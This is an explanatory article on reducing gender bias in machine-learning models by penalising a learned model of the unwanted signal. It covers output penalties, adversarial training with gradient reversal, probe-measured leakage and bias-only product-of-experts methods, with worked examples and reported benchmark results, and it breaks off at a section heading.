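# Reducing gender bias in AI models by penalising a learned model of the unwanted signal

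## What it means to attenuate an unwanted signal

Gender bias in an AI model is a systematic difference, by gender, in what the model predicts about people or how well it serves them. In language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, the clearest examples involve jobs. The model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about a carpenter with "he". It learns this bias from text that people wrote, along with grammar, facts and whatever else lowers its prediction error.

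Developers can reduce gender bias by editing the training text, filtering the finished model's answers, or changing the training objective. In the third approach, the developer builds a model of the unwanted signal, which is a statistical regularity in the data that the main model should not use, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". The developer then penalises the main model to the extent that it carries or uses that signal. The strength of the penalty is adjustable, so the developer can attenuate the signal, or weaken it by degrees, rather than delete it outright.

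### How a model learns gender, and why it can exaggerate

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Over many sentences, this loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in some corpus "she" follows "nurse" 90% of the time and "he" 10%. The best possible prediction after "nurse" is then "she" with probability 0.9, so a model that fits the corpus perfectly also reproduces its association between nurses and women.

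But how often people write about a situation need not match how often it happens. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) call this gap reporting bias in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured it in Dolma, the open text collection used to train the language model OLMo. They counted gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female, and women appeared less often than US labour statistics would predict.

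A model can also end up more skewed than its data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found this in a system that labels who is doing what in a photograph. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the system's predictions. This happens partly because, when a picture is unclear and the system must give one answer, "woman" is the likelier answer, so the system gives it every time even though it is right only two times in three. A language model that always outputs its likeliest word would likewise turn the 90% in the nurse corpus into 100%.

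Forced choices do not explain everything. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) looked at the predicted probabilities before the system settles on an answer, and found significant amplification there too, in about half of the activities. In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, saw amplification mainly where group membership was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to recognise. Gender then works as a shortcut. (Amplification can appear even on images balanced by gender, a case for the next section.)

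The same drift occurs in text. Thaler and colleagues scored each occupation by its distance from an even gender split. The average distance was 0.25 (a 75/25 split) in Dolma and 0.35 (an 85/15 split) in text that the base version of OLMo generated.

Newer models go through much more training after the base stage, which can make female characters more common without removing the association between gender and job. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender. By the last stage of post-training, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model, but the ranking of jobs by those odds persisted. The odds were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Counting only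 how often the model wrote "she" would have shown the overall increase but missed the remaining differences between jobs.

### The general recipe

Most of the methods in this field share one form:

total loss = task loss + λ × (a measure of the unwanted signal)

The task loss is the loss the model would minimise without the penalty, such as cross-entropy. The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 the model trains as usual; as λ grows, training trades more task performance for a weaker signal. The measure of the signal comes from the signal model, which may be a gender classifier, a list of word pairs or a direction inside the network.

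The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) collects dozens of variants. Some act on the representation, the list of numbers the network computes from its input before producing an output. The penalty can be the distance between the representations of "he" and "she", or the mutual information between the representation and the attribute A (how much knowing one tells you about the other). It can also come from an adversary, a classifier trained to predict A from the representation while the main model is trained to make that prediction fail.

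Other methods change the weight of each training example. The developer trains a deliberately limited model that learns only the shortcut, then reduces the weight of the examples that this bias-only model gets right. This discounts parts of the task loss rather than adding a new term, but the effect is similar because using the shortcut now lowers the main model's loss by less.

Finally, the penalty can apply to unequal probabilities in the model's output. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* warns that bias in a model's representations is only weakly related to bias in the tasks the model later performs. The choice of where to apply the penalty therefore matters, because penalising one kind of bias may have little effect on the other.

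### The nurse example

An output penalty is the easiest to follow by hand. Take the nurse corpus again, write p for the probability of "she", and let "he" have the remaining 1 − p. Add a penalty on the size of the log ratio between the two (several published methods use a loss of this kind, averaged over word pairs):

loss = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p) + λ |ln(p / (1 − p))|

For p above 0.5, setting the derivative to zero gives

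−0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p) + λ/(p(1 − p)) = 0

and multiplying through by p(1 − p) leaves p = 0.9 − λ. Each 0.1 of penalty weight takes 0.1 off the probability of "she", until it reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.4. There it stays, because past that point the penalty would start to rise again on the other side.

The table gives the extra cross-entropy in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The last two columns show the same penalty applied to a sentence that begins "My sister is a nurse, and", where the next word is "she" in, say, 99% of cases.

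| λ | p(she) after "nurse" | Extra loss | p(she) after "my sister is a nurse" | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the loss at this word by 0.12 nats. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds another 0.25, bringing the loss to 0.69, more than double the original 0.33. The basic argument for attenuating a signal instead of deleting it is that the first reductions add less loss than the later ones. However, a single penalty weight removes weak stereotypes before strong ones. At λ = 0.1, a job with a mild 60/40 skew becomes perfectly even, while "nurse" is still at 80/20.

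The sister columns show the problem with the penalty, which depends only on the two probabilities and not on why they differ. "She" is a correct inference from the word "sister", but at λ = 0.4 the model gives "he" a 41% chance and incurs a greater loss than it did for the stereotype.

Factual gender is gender that the text states or entails, either through words like "sister", "father" or "waitress" (which Stańczak and Augenstein call lexical gender) or through a pronoun that already refers to the person. Stereotyped gender is guessed from something else, such as the person's job. Gadhia and colleagues made this distinction in their experiment by using one set of prompts that stated the worker's gender and another that left it open. A penalty could apply only where the text leaves gender open, but this would require a way to identify those cases, and any errors in identifying them would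 carry over into the model.

A model's guess about gender can be statistically accurate. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses US labour figures in which 90% of nurses were women, so 0.9 is a well-calibrated probability that an unknown American nurse is a woman. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) makes the wider point that some learned expectations are useful knowledge, such as the expectation that a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. The developer decides whether a signal is unwanted based on how the model will be used. For example, the 0.9 estimate is harmful in a program that sorts job applications, though it would be harmless in a crossword helper.

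### How researchers measure the result

Five tests recur in the experiments, and each has blind spots.

WinoBias tests whether a system links a pronoun to the right person. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) quotes the item "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The paired sentence uses "she" instead, and the pronoun refers to the physician in both. The bias measure is accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on those that go against it, ideally zero. Zhao and colleagues, who built the test, found that on the harder sentences a neural system scored 74.9 when they fit the stereotype and 47.7 when they went against it. After they retrained it with gender-swapped text, less biased word representations and anonymised names, the scores were 62.4 and 60.3. Removing the cue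 did not lower the average, which stayed at 61.3, because WinoBias is designed so that gender doesn't help find the right answer, which is not true of the nurse corpus.

The test's makers caution that it can show that a model is biased but can't prove that it isn't. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the test covers only two genders and 40 occupations. The test also misses bias in verbs and objects, which is why *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) introduced a separate dataset.

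*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) offers a language model three ways to complete a sentence. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). An ideal model prefers the stereotype to its opposite in 50% of items and a meaningful word to nonsense in 100%. The second measure is needed because a model that picks at random also scores 50% on the first. A model with strong prejudices in both directions can also average 50%. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the score also doesn't show where in a network the bias sits.

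**CrowS-Pairs** compares two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair in *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) mentions a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", with "male" in the second version. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyping sentence more likely, and the ideal is again 50%. On the gender pairs, three widely used models of the time scored between 57% and 65%. The pairs reflect only American stereotypes. More seriously, the dataset's page, *CrowS-Pairs*, now warns that noise in the data may make it a poor indicator of bias. The warning follows a critique by Blodgett and colleagues. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, they found ambiguities about the intended stereotype in nearly half the items across four datasets, including WinoBias and StereoSet. Small differences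 in scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is less biased than another.

**BBQ**, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a more reliable test. *BBQ* (2021) contains 58,492 examples and poses its questions both with and without the information needed to answer them. In one item, described in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), the question is whether the girl or the boy is bad at maths. The right answer is whatever the text supports, or "unknown" if the text does not settle the question. BBQ is therefore the only test here that directly checks whether a model still uses the facts it has. The ideal result is full accuracy with a bias score of zero, on a scale from −100 to +100. A zero alone proves little, because a model too weak to follow the question can get one by guessing, which *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls "vacuous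 neutrality".

**Bias in Bios** is closest to a real decision. A classifier reads a short online biography and predicts the person's occupation. An invented example is "She trained in Boston and has ten years of experience in intensive care", with the label "nurse". The score is the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly minus the share of men, and is ideally zero. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found that the gaps follow existing gender imbalances in occupations and can make them worse. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and a classifier finds 60% of the women and 80% of the men. Its list of surgeons has 12 women and 64 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 16%. Removing names and pronouns left some bias, because other words also indicated gender. The score covers only one kind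 of error, and a network can have a gap of zero while still fully encoding gender.

Demographic parity, a general standard of fairness, holds when the model gives a favourable prediction to the same share of each group. Equal error rates, another general standard, hold when the model makes mistakes equally often in each group among people with the same true outcome. A classifier that is never wrong has equal error rates, but it violates demographic parity whenever the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome.

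### What the evidence has to settle

All five tests measure expressed bias, the bias visible in a model's outputs. Reducing it does not necessarily reduce encoded bias, which is what someone can still read from the model's representations. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which debiasing a model increased its encoded bias. To check whether a method has removed the signal or only hidden it, researchers train a probe, a fresh classifier that predicts gender from the finished model's representations. The extent to which the probe beats chance is called the leakage.

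Attenuating an unwanted signal can also remove gender information that the model needs. For example, a method that reduces gender bias in how a model reads "nurse" but makes it worse at reading "sister" has not obviously improved the model.

It is also unclear how far success with gender carries over to other signals. English marks gender with a short list of words, so a model of that signal is unusually easy to build. Research has concentrated on this easy case. Gupta and colleagues found that 48% of papers on bias in language models address gender and 15% address race, and that over 90% focus on English. A developer who wants to weaken another signal may have no word list and will have to learn the signal from examples.

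## Experiments with an adversary that predicts gender

An adversary learns the unwanted signal from training examples that the developer has labelled with the attribute A, such as gender, so it needs no word list.

### How the training works

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation h. A task classifier uses h to predict the label the developer cares about, such as the occupation described in a biography. The adversary uses h to predict gender. The parts have opposed losses:

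adversary: minimise L_adv

encoder and task classifier: minimise L_task − λ L_adv

Both losses are usually cross-entropy. This is the general recipe with −L_adv as the measure of the signal, since −L_adv is high when the adversary predicts gender well.

In each training step, the encoder computes h for a batch of examples, and the task classifier and adversary make their predictions. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change each loss. The adversary's weights are adjusted to lower L_adv, the task classifier's to lower L_task, and the encoder's to lower L_task and raise L_adv.

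A gradient-reversal layer does all this in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it for a different problem, making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes h forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ. Suppose the gradient for one number in h is −0.2, so raising that number would lower the adversary's loss. Without the layer, training would raise the number. With λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.2 instead, so training lowers the number and makes gender harder to predict.

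Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained a network against an adversary that predicts gender before this became common. Their network predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and they updated the adversary and the rest of the network in turn. They found the two hard to balance. An encoder can trivially satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same representation, so the task loss has to keep the representation informative. The encoder also gets only weak gradients from a very good adversary and useless ones from a very bad one. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90%, and to pause the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%.

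### An adversary on the output

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its representation. The adversary's other inputs then determine the standard of fairness. If it receives only the prediction, the model has to reach demographic parity, because the adversary could use any difference between the groups' predictions to predict gender. If it also receives the true label, the standard becomes equal error rates, and predictions may differ between groups as far as the true labels do. On the census task, this second version brought the error rates of men and women to within 1% of each other.

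Their update rule also subtracts the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, because a step that lowers the task loss can happen to help the adversary. They proved that the method reaches the chosen standard if training converges, the adversary is as good as possible and its loss has a convenient mathematical shape. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet these assumptions.

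The output version allows a model to keep using the protected attribute r, as one simulation shows. The model predicted an outcome from r (0 or 1) and a measurement u. Ordinary training gave log-odds of 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have been enough, because u was correlated with it. With the adversary, the log-odds became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, so the model used r to subtract the group difference from u.

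An adversary on the representation aims at something stricter than equal outputs. If no classifier can recover gender from h, then no prediction made from h can depend on gender, and demographic parity follows whatever the groups' base rates are. (When the base rates differ, this has an unavoidable cost in accuracy, which a later section derives.)

### What a fresh classifier still finds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the stricter aim is met. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network common at the time, on about 160,000 tweets per dataset. In one task it predicted whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and in the other whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were the author's gender, age group and race (which the dataset inferred from dialect and location).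 They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time and no attribute was correlated with the task.

The encoder learned the attributes anyway. Without an adversary, a probe predicted gender from the mention model's representation with 60.1% accuracy, not far below the 67.7% of a network trained only to predict gender.

Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary with λ = 1. Its accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, it still predicted every attribute better than chance.

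| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

For gender, the adversary reduced leakage only from 10.1 points above chance to 8.5, and task accuracy fell by 1.9 points. It did better with race in the emoji task, where it removed more than half of the leakage, but the probe still reached 59.7% accuracy on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

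Probes reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy even on the tweets the encoder trained on, so overfitting does not fully explain the leakage. Rare words accounted for some of it, probably because they get few updates during training and so keep their association with one group. Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a better-protected one, and traced most of the leakage to the layer that combines the words into a sentence.

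### Why an adversary at 50% proves little

The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier predicts gender at one point in training. The encoder only has to fool the adversary's current weights, whereas a probe is trained to convergence on fixed representations.

A minimal example makes the difference clear. Suppose the representation is a single number, θ for every woman and −θ for every man, so that it reveals gender perfectly unless θ is zero. The adversary multiplies the number by a weight w and turns the result into a probability. Write s for the probability it gives to the wrong gender. With very small training steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

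dw/dt = sθ

dθ/dt = −λsw

So θ² + λw² stays constant. The pair (w, θ) circles around zero, and θ passes through zero without stopping. The adversary predicts everyone's gender correctly for part of each cycle and incorrectly for the rest. If w and θ are both small, its accuracy averages about 50%. Yet a probe trained on the representation frozen at almost any moment would predict everyone's gender correctly.

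Real representations have hundreds of numbers and may not behave like this, but the example does expose a flaw in the reversed loss. The loss rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, yet a classifier that is always wrong about a binary attribute reveals as much as one that is always right, because anyone can flip its answers.

Elazar and Goldberg tried several stronger adversaries. The standard setup had left 8.5 points of gender leakage. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 left 5.4, and raising λ to 1.5 left 4.9. Training against five adversaries at once left 4.1, but task accuracy fell to 74.3%.

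Stronger adversarial training did not reliably help. At λ = 2, gender leakage rose back to 7.2 points. On a version of the emoji data in which race was correlated with the emoji, the standard adversary left 10.6 points of leakage and every larger one left more. At λ = 5 the emoji classifier never got above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. They concluded that developers should not rely on adversarial training to make a representation free of an attribute. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) likewise warns that a strong classifier may uncover bias that a weak adversary missed, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

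### The Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, changed the loss instead. They inserted a small network, the scrubber, between the encoder (the language model BERT) and the task classifier. They trained the encoder and scrubber to increase the adversary's entropy, or uncertainty, which is highest when the adversary gives each gender a probability of 50%. Making the adversary confidently wrong therefore no longer counts as a success. In the one-number example, θ would now shrink towards zero instead of circling.

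They also tried a loss that only lowered the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the adversary ended up predicting the opposite gender, and a probe could still recover the correct one. So the flaw described above also occurred in a real network.

The team tested the scrubber on eight datasets, using a probe scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would usually score 50. On four sets of dialogue, the scrubber lowered the probe's score for gender from between 67 and 75 without an adversary to between 41 and 56. On a fifth set, with three gender classes and a chance score of 33, it fell from 51 to 30. On the Bias in Bios biographies, it fell from 62 to 57. Most task scores barely changed.

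On the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used for gender, leakage dropped from 18.5 points above chance to 0.8, and task accuracy was unaffected. This is much better than the earlier 4.1, especially as BERT had initially encoded more gender information. Race was harder to remove, with leakage falling from 31.2 points to 8.2, still above the 4.8 that remained in the smaller LSTM with five adversaries.

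Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that the scrubber does not leak the attribute, provided that training converges and the adversary is optimal. In practice, BERT's output, one step before the scrubber, often still contained the information. On the tweets, a probe for gender scored 62 on BERT's output and 49 on the scrubber's. Anyone who reused the encoder without the scrubber would get much of the gender information back.

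### Leakage elsewhere in a large language model

This problem is larger in current language models, which produce a representation for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to Llama-3.1-8B while fine-tuning it to summarise hospital stays. The adversary predicted the patient's recorded race from the representation of the last token in the prompt. There were five equally large groups, so chance accuracy was 20%.

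At the best checkpoint, two kinds of newly trained probe predicted race from the last token's representation with 20.3% and 20.6% accuracy, indistinguishable from chance. A linear probe had reached only 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little information about race to remove. Probes still reached about 32% on the average of all the prompt's token representations, a vector that search systems often store. When the team trained the adversary on this average instead, probe accuracy fell no lower than 30.8%. For gender, leakage from the last token also decreased, while the average remained highly predictive.

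The success was also temporary. After 800 more training steps with the same λ, the probes were back at about 23%. Raising λ to 0.5 did not prevent this, and it halved the summaries' overlap with the reference text. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using fresh probes to test saved checkpoints on the exact vector that a system will store or share, instead of defaulting to the last checkpoint.

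Voice data show a similar pattern. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a larger λ made gender and accent harder for linear probes to recover, but non-linear probes still recovered some of the information. The error rate in recognising speakers rose from 24% at λ = 0.2 to 29% at λ = 0.5.

### Effects on what a model predicts

Removing only some of the gender information from a model's representation can still reduce the bias in its outputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two photograph collections, COCO, labelled with everyday objects, and imSitu, labelled with activities. They trained a new classifier to predict the gender of the person in a photograph from the main model's outputs alone.

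Some of that predictability comes from the photographs themselves, in which women and men appear with different objects and activities. Even the correct labels predicted gender with 68% accuracy in both collections. To isolate the model's own contribution, the team added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model. They defined bias amplification as the accuracy of predicting gender from the model's outputs minus the accuracy from these degraded labels. It was 9.9 points on COCO (calculated from unrounded accuracies of about 70.5% and 60.5%) and 20.5 points on imSitu.

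They then removed photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women. Amplification did not fall, measuring 10.4 points on COCO and 21.6 on imSitu. They explain this by noting that developers can balance only what they have labelled. If children appear in many cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men across the whole collection, a model that uses children as a cue for cooking will predict cooking too often for women. This can happen even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data.

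The adversary, called a critic in the paper, worked best on the last convolutional layer. It cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out every person in the COCO images left more amplification (6.0 points). It also lowered F1 by 5.0 points, because it hid objects that people were holding. The improvement looks smaller when measured by raw predictability. Gender could still be predicted from the outputs with 64.9% accuracy on COCO, down from 70.5%, and 62.7% on imSitu, down from 76.9%.

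*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker effect in a newer test on imSitu. The classifier was trained on features from CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Adding an adversary reduced amplification from 8.7 to 7.2 points, about 17%, and accuracy from 44.1% to 42.8%. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but one likely reason for the smaller effect is that the CLIP features stayed fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their whole network against the adversary.

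Tong and colleagues also built a version that first scores each image on nearly 2,000 named concepts, such as "a kitchen". Deleting the concepts most associated with gender and retraining did not reduce bias, apparently because the model recovered gender from combinations of the remaining concepts. Keeping only the strongest concept scores for each image and adding an adversary worked better, giving amplification of 6.3 points and accuracy of 42.7%.

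### Balancing the data and keeping the attribute

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) took nearly the opposite approach. They balanced the training data within each class and gave the model the attribute as an input.

One way to balance the groups is to give each example a weight equal to the size of its class divided by the number of groups times the size of its group in that class. If 20 of 100 surgeons in the data are women, each woman gets a weight of 100/(2 × 20) = 2.5 and each man 100/(2 × 80) = 0.625, so both groups have the same total weight. Discarding examples from the larger group worked better in their experiments, even though this left only 37,000 of 257,000 biographies.

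To use the attribute, the network has one shared encoder and an extra encoder for each group, which is active only for members of that group. The table compares this with adversarial training. The gap is the root mean square of the Bias in Bios score over classes. The tweets are used for a sentiment task with race as the attribute.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gender gap | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: race gap |
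|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.3% | 16.0 | 71.6% | 31.0 |
| One adversary | 81.1% | 12.7 | 74.3% | 22.2 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 81.1% | 12.6 | 74.5% | 18.5 |
| Balanced data | 79.4% | 9.7 | 74.0% | 21.5 |
| Balanced data and attribute | 79.4% | 9.2 | 74.9% | 13.8 |
| Attribute only | 82.4% | 19.2 | 64.8% | 65.2 |

Giving the model the attribute without balancing the data makes the bias worse, because the model uses the attribute as a shortcut. After balancing, providing the attribute helps, much as r helped in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. On the biographies, balancing accounts for most of the reduction in bias, but it lowers accuracy more than an adversary does. Han and colleagues note that the diverse adversaries did better in later experiments with more tuning, so the table may understate how well that method works. Their model needs each person's gender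 as an input when it makes a prediction, although it can average over the group encoders when gender is unknown.

These results are consistent with the finding that balanced photographs leave amplification unchanged. The gap compares how often a model is right about women and men in the same occupation, while amplification measures how much its outputs reveal about gender, so a method can reduce one without reducing the other.

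### Gradient reversal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use gradient reversal, including for signals that have no obvious word list. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) applies it to a system for prioritising flood aid in Bangladesh, where the adversary predicts the district so that the damage estimate does not depend on it.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) suggests that an adversary works better in addition to editing the text than as a replacement for it. The study used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models on the biased scores, as an employer with a biased hiring record would, and used the fair scores to identify the 100 best candidates. They measured the difference between the share of men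 and the share of women in this group whom a model also ranked in its top 100.

They repeated this with nine models that turn text into numbers, from older word vectors to OpenAI's embedding models. On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the difference for all nine. With RoBERTa it fell from 55 to 21 percentage points, but with BERT only from 53 to 49.

Removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, without any adversary, did better for eight of the nine models and left differences of 9 to 21 points. A classifier could still predict gender from the edited text with 75% to 80% accuracy. When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys applied gradient reversal to the edited biographies, the difference shrank for five of the models and grew for the other four, even though an adversary ought to be most useful against this remaining signal, which no word list captures.

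## Experiments with a model that learns only the bias

Adversarial training removes a signal from a representation that has already begun to carry it. A bias-only model learns the signal first, which leaves the main model less to gain from learning it too. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, did this in two stages. They trained a bias-only model that saw too little of the input to do the task properly. They then froze it and trained the main model on a combined prediction:

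p_combined = softmax(log p_main + log p_bias)

Each p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Adding their logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the softmax rescales the results so that they sum to one. This way of combining models is called a product of experts. The loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, but training changes only the main model. Afterwards the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model.

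### How the gradient changes

Suppose there are two possible answers. The bias-only model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the right answer's score is one minus that answer's probability. On this example, the main model's gradient would be 0.5 if it were trained alone, but is 0.1 in the product. The main model therefore learns a fifth as much from an example that the bias already explains.

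Two related methods change the weight of each example instead of combining predictions. Reweighting multiplies the example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right answer. Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), raises that weight to a power γ, which the paper sets to 2. The table gives the gradient under each method when the main model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5.

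| Bias-only model's probability for the right answer | Product of experts | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

All three methods shift the learning towards examples on which the bias gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the bias-only model sees only the job and learns from the nurse corpus to give "she" a probability of 0.9 after "nurse". The combined prediction then fits the corpus best when the main model gives "she" 0.5, because the bias-only model already accounts for the whole 90/10 split. After "My sister is a nurse, and", the odds of "she" in the data are 99 to 1. The bias-only model supplies 9 to 1 and the main model supplies the remaining factor of 11, so the main model on its own gives "she" 92%. The output penalty from the first section left only 59% here once it had removed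 the stereotype. The product of experts keeps more of the factual gender information because it discounts only what the job can predict.

The method can also weaken the signal without removing it. If the developer multiplies log p_bias by a constant g, the main model's log-odds for "she" after "nurse" become (1 − g) × ln 9. The probability of "she" is then 0.75 at g = 0.5 and 0.5 at g = 1. Above g = 1 the method overcorrects, and at g = 2 the probability falls to 0.1. The exponent γ has the same effect in this example, so γ = 2 would reverse the stereotype if the bias-only model were this accurate.

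### Shortcuts in datasets

Researchers developed these methods mainly for dataset shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have little to do with the task. In MNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI has two well-known shortcuts. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are often contradictions, and pairs whose sentences share most of their words are often implications. A test set called HANS contains pairs that share most of their words even though the first sentence doesn't imply the second, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

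Models that answer questions about images can also rely on shortcuts. The VQA-CP dataset was built to expose this. The most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis" in its training set and "skiing" in its test set. For this dataset, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that received the question type but not the image.

A product of experts is the right way to combine the models if, among examples with the same label, the biased features are unrelated to everything else in the input. To test what happens when this condition fails, Clark and colleagues added an artificial token to the MNLI sentences. In 80% of the examples, the token matched the label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second token, hidden from the bias-only model, marked whether the first was random. On the random examples, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model.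 It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the answer indicated by the first token, when an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

They therefore added a learned gate, g(x), which sets how much the bias-only model counts for each example:

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + g(x) log p_bias)

The network computes the gate g(x) from the main model's last hidden layer and keeps it above zero. In the artificial test, the gate settled at 0.00 where the token was random and at about 1.91 where it was informative. The main model then gave the token's answer 34.5%, close to the ideal.

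The gate can also fail, because the main model can learn the shortcut itself while the gate falls towards zero and switches off the bias-only model. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which misleading sentences repeat words from the question, and the gate averaged 0.13. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty on the entropy of the gated bias-only prediction, which is high when that prediction is close to uniform, and the gate's average rose to 5.16.

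The table gives F1 for the two reading tests and accuracy for the others. BERT is the main model for HANS and MNLI. MNLI and SQuAD are ordinary test data, on which the shortcuts still work.

| Method | VQA-CP | HANS | MNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 62.4 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 69.2 | 83.5 | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 67.9 | 83.0 | 47.2 | 78.6 |
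| Learned gate | 48.7 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Learned gate and entropy penalty | 52.1 | 66.2 | 84.0 | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The gain on VQA-CP is large. Two earlier adversarial methods had scored 41.2 and 42.3 on the same test. However, Clark and colleagues had no separate data with a similar shift, so they chose the strength of the entropy penalty on the test set itself, which biases the result in the last row upward. No method did best on every test, and the simplest, reweighting, did best on HANS.

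### The accuracy lost on ordinary data

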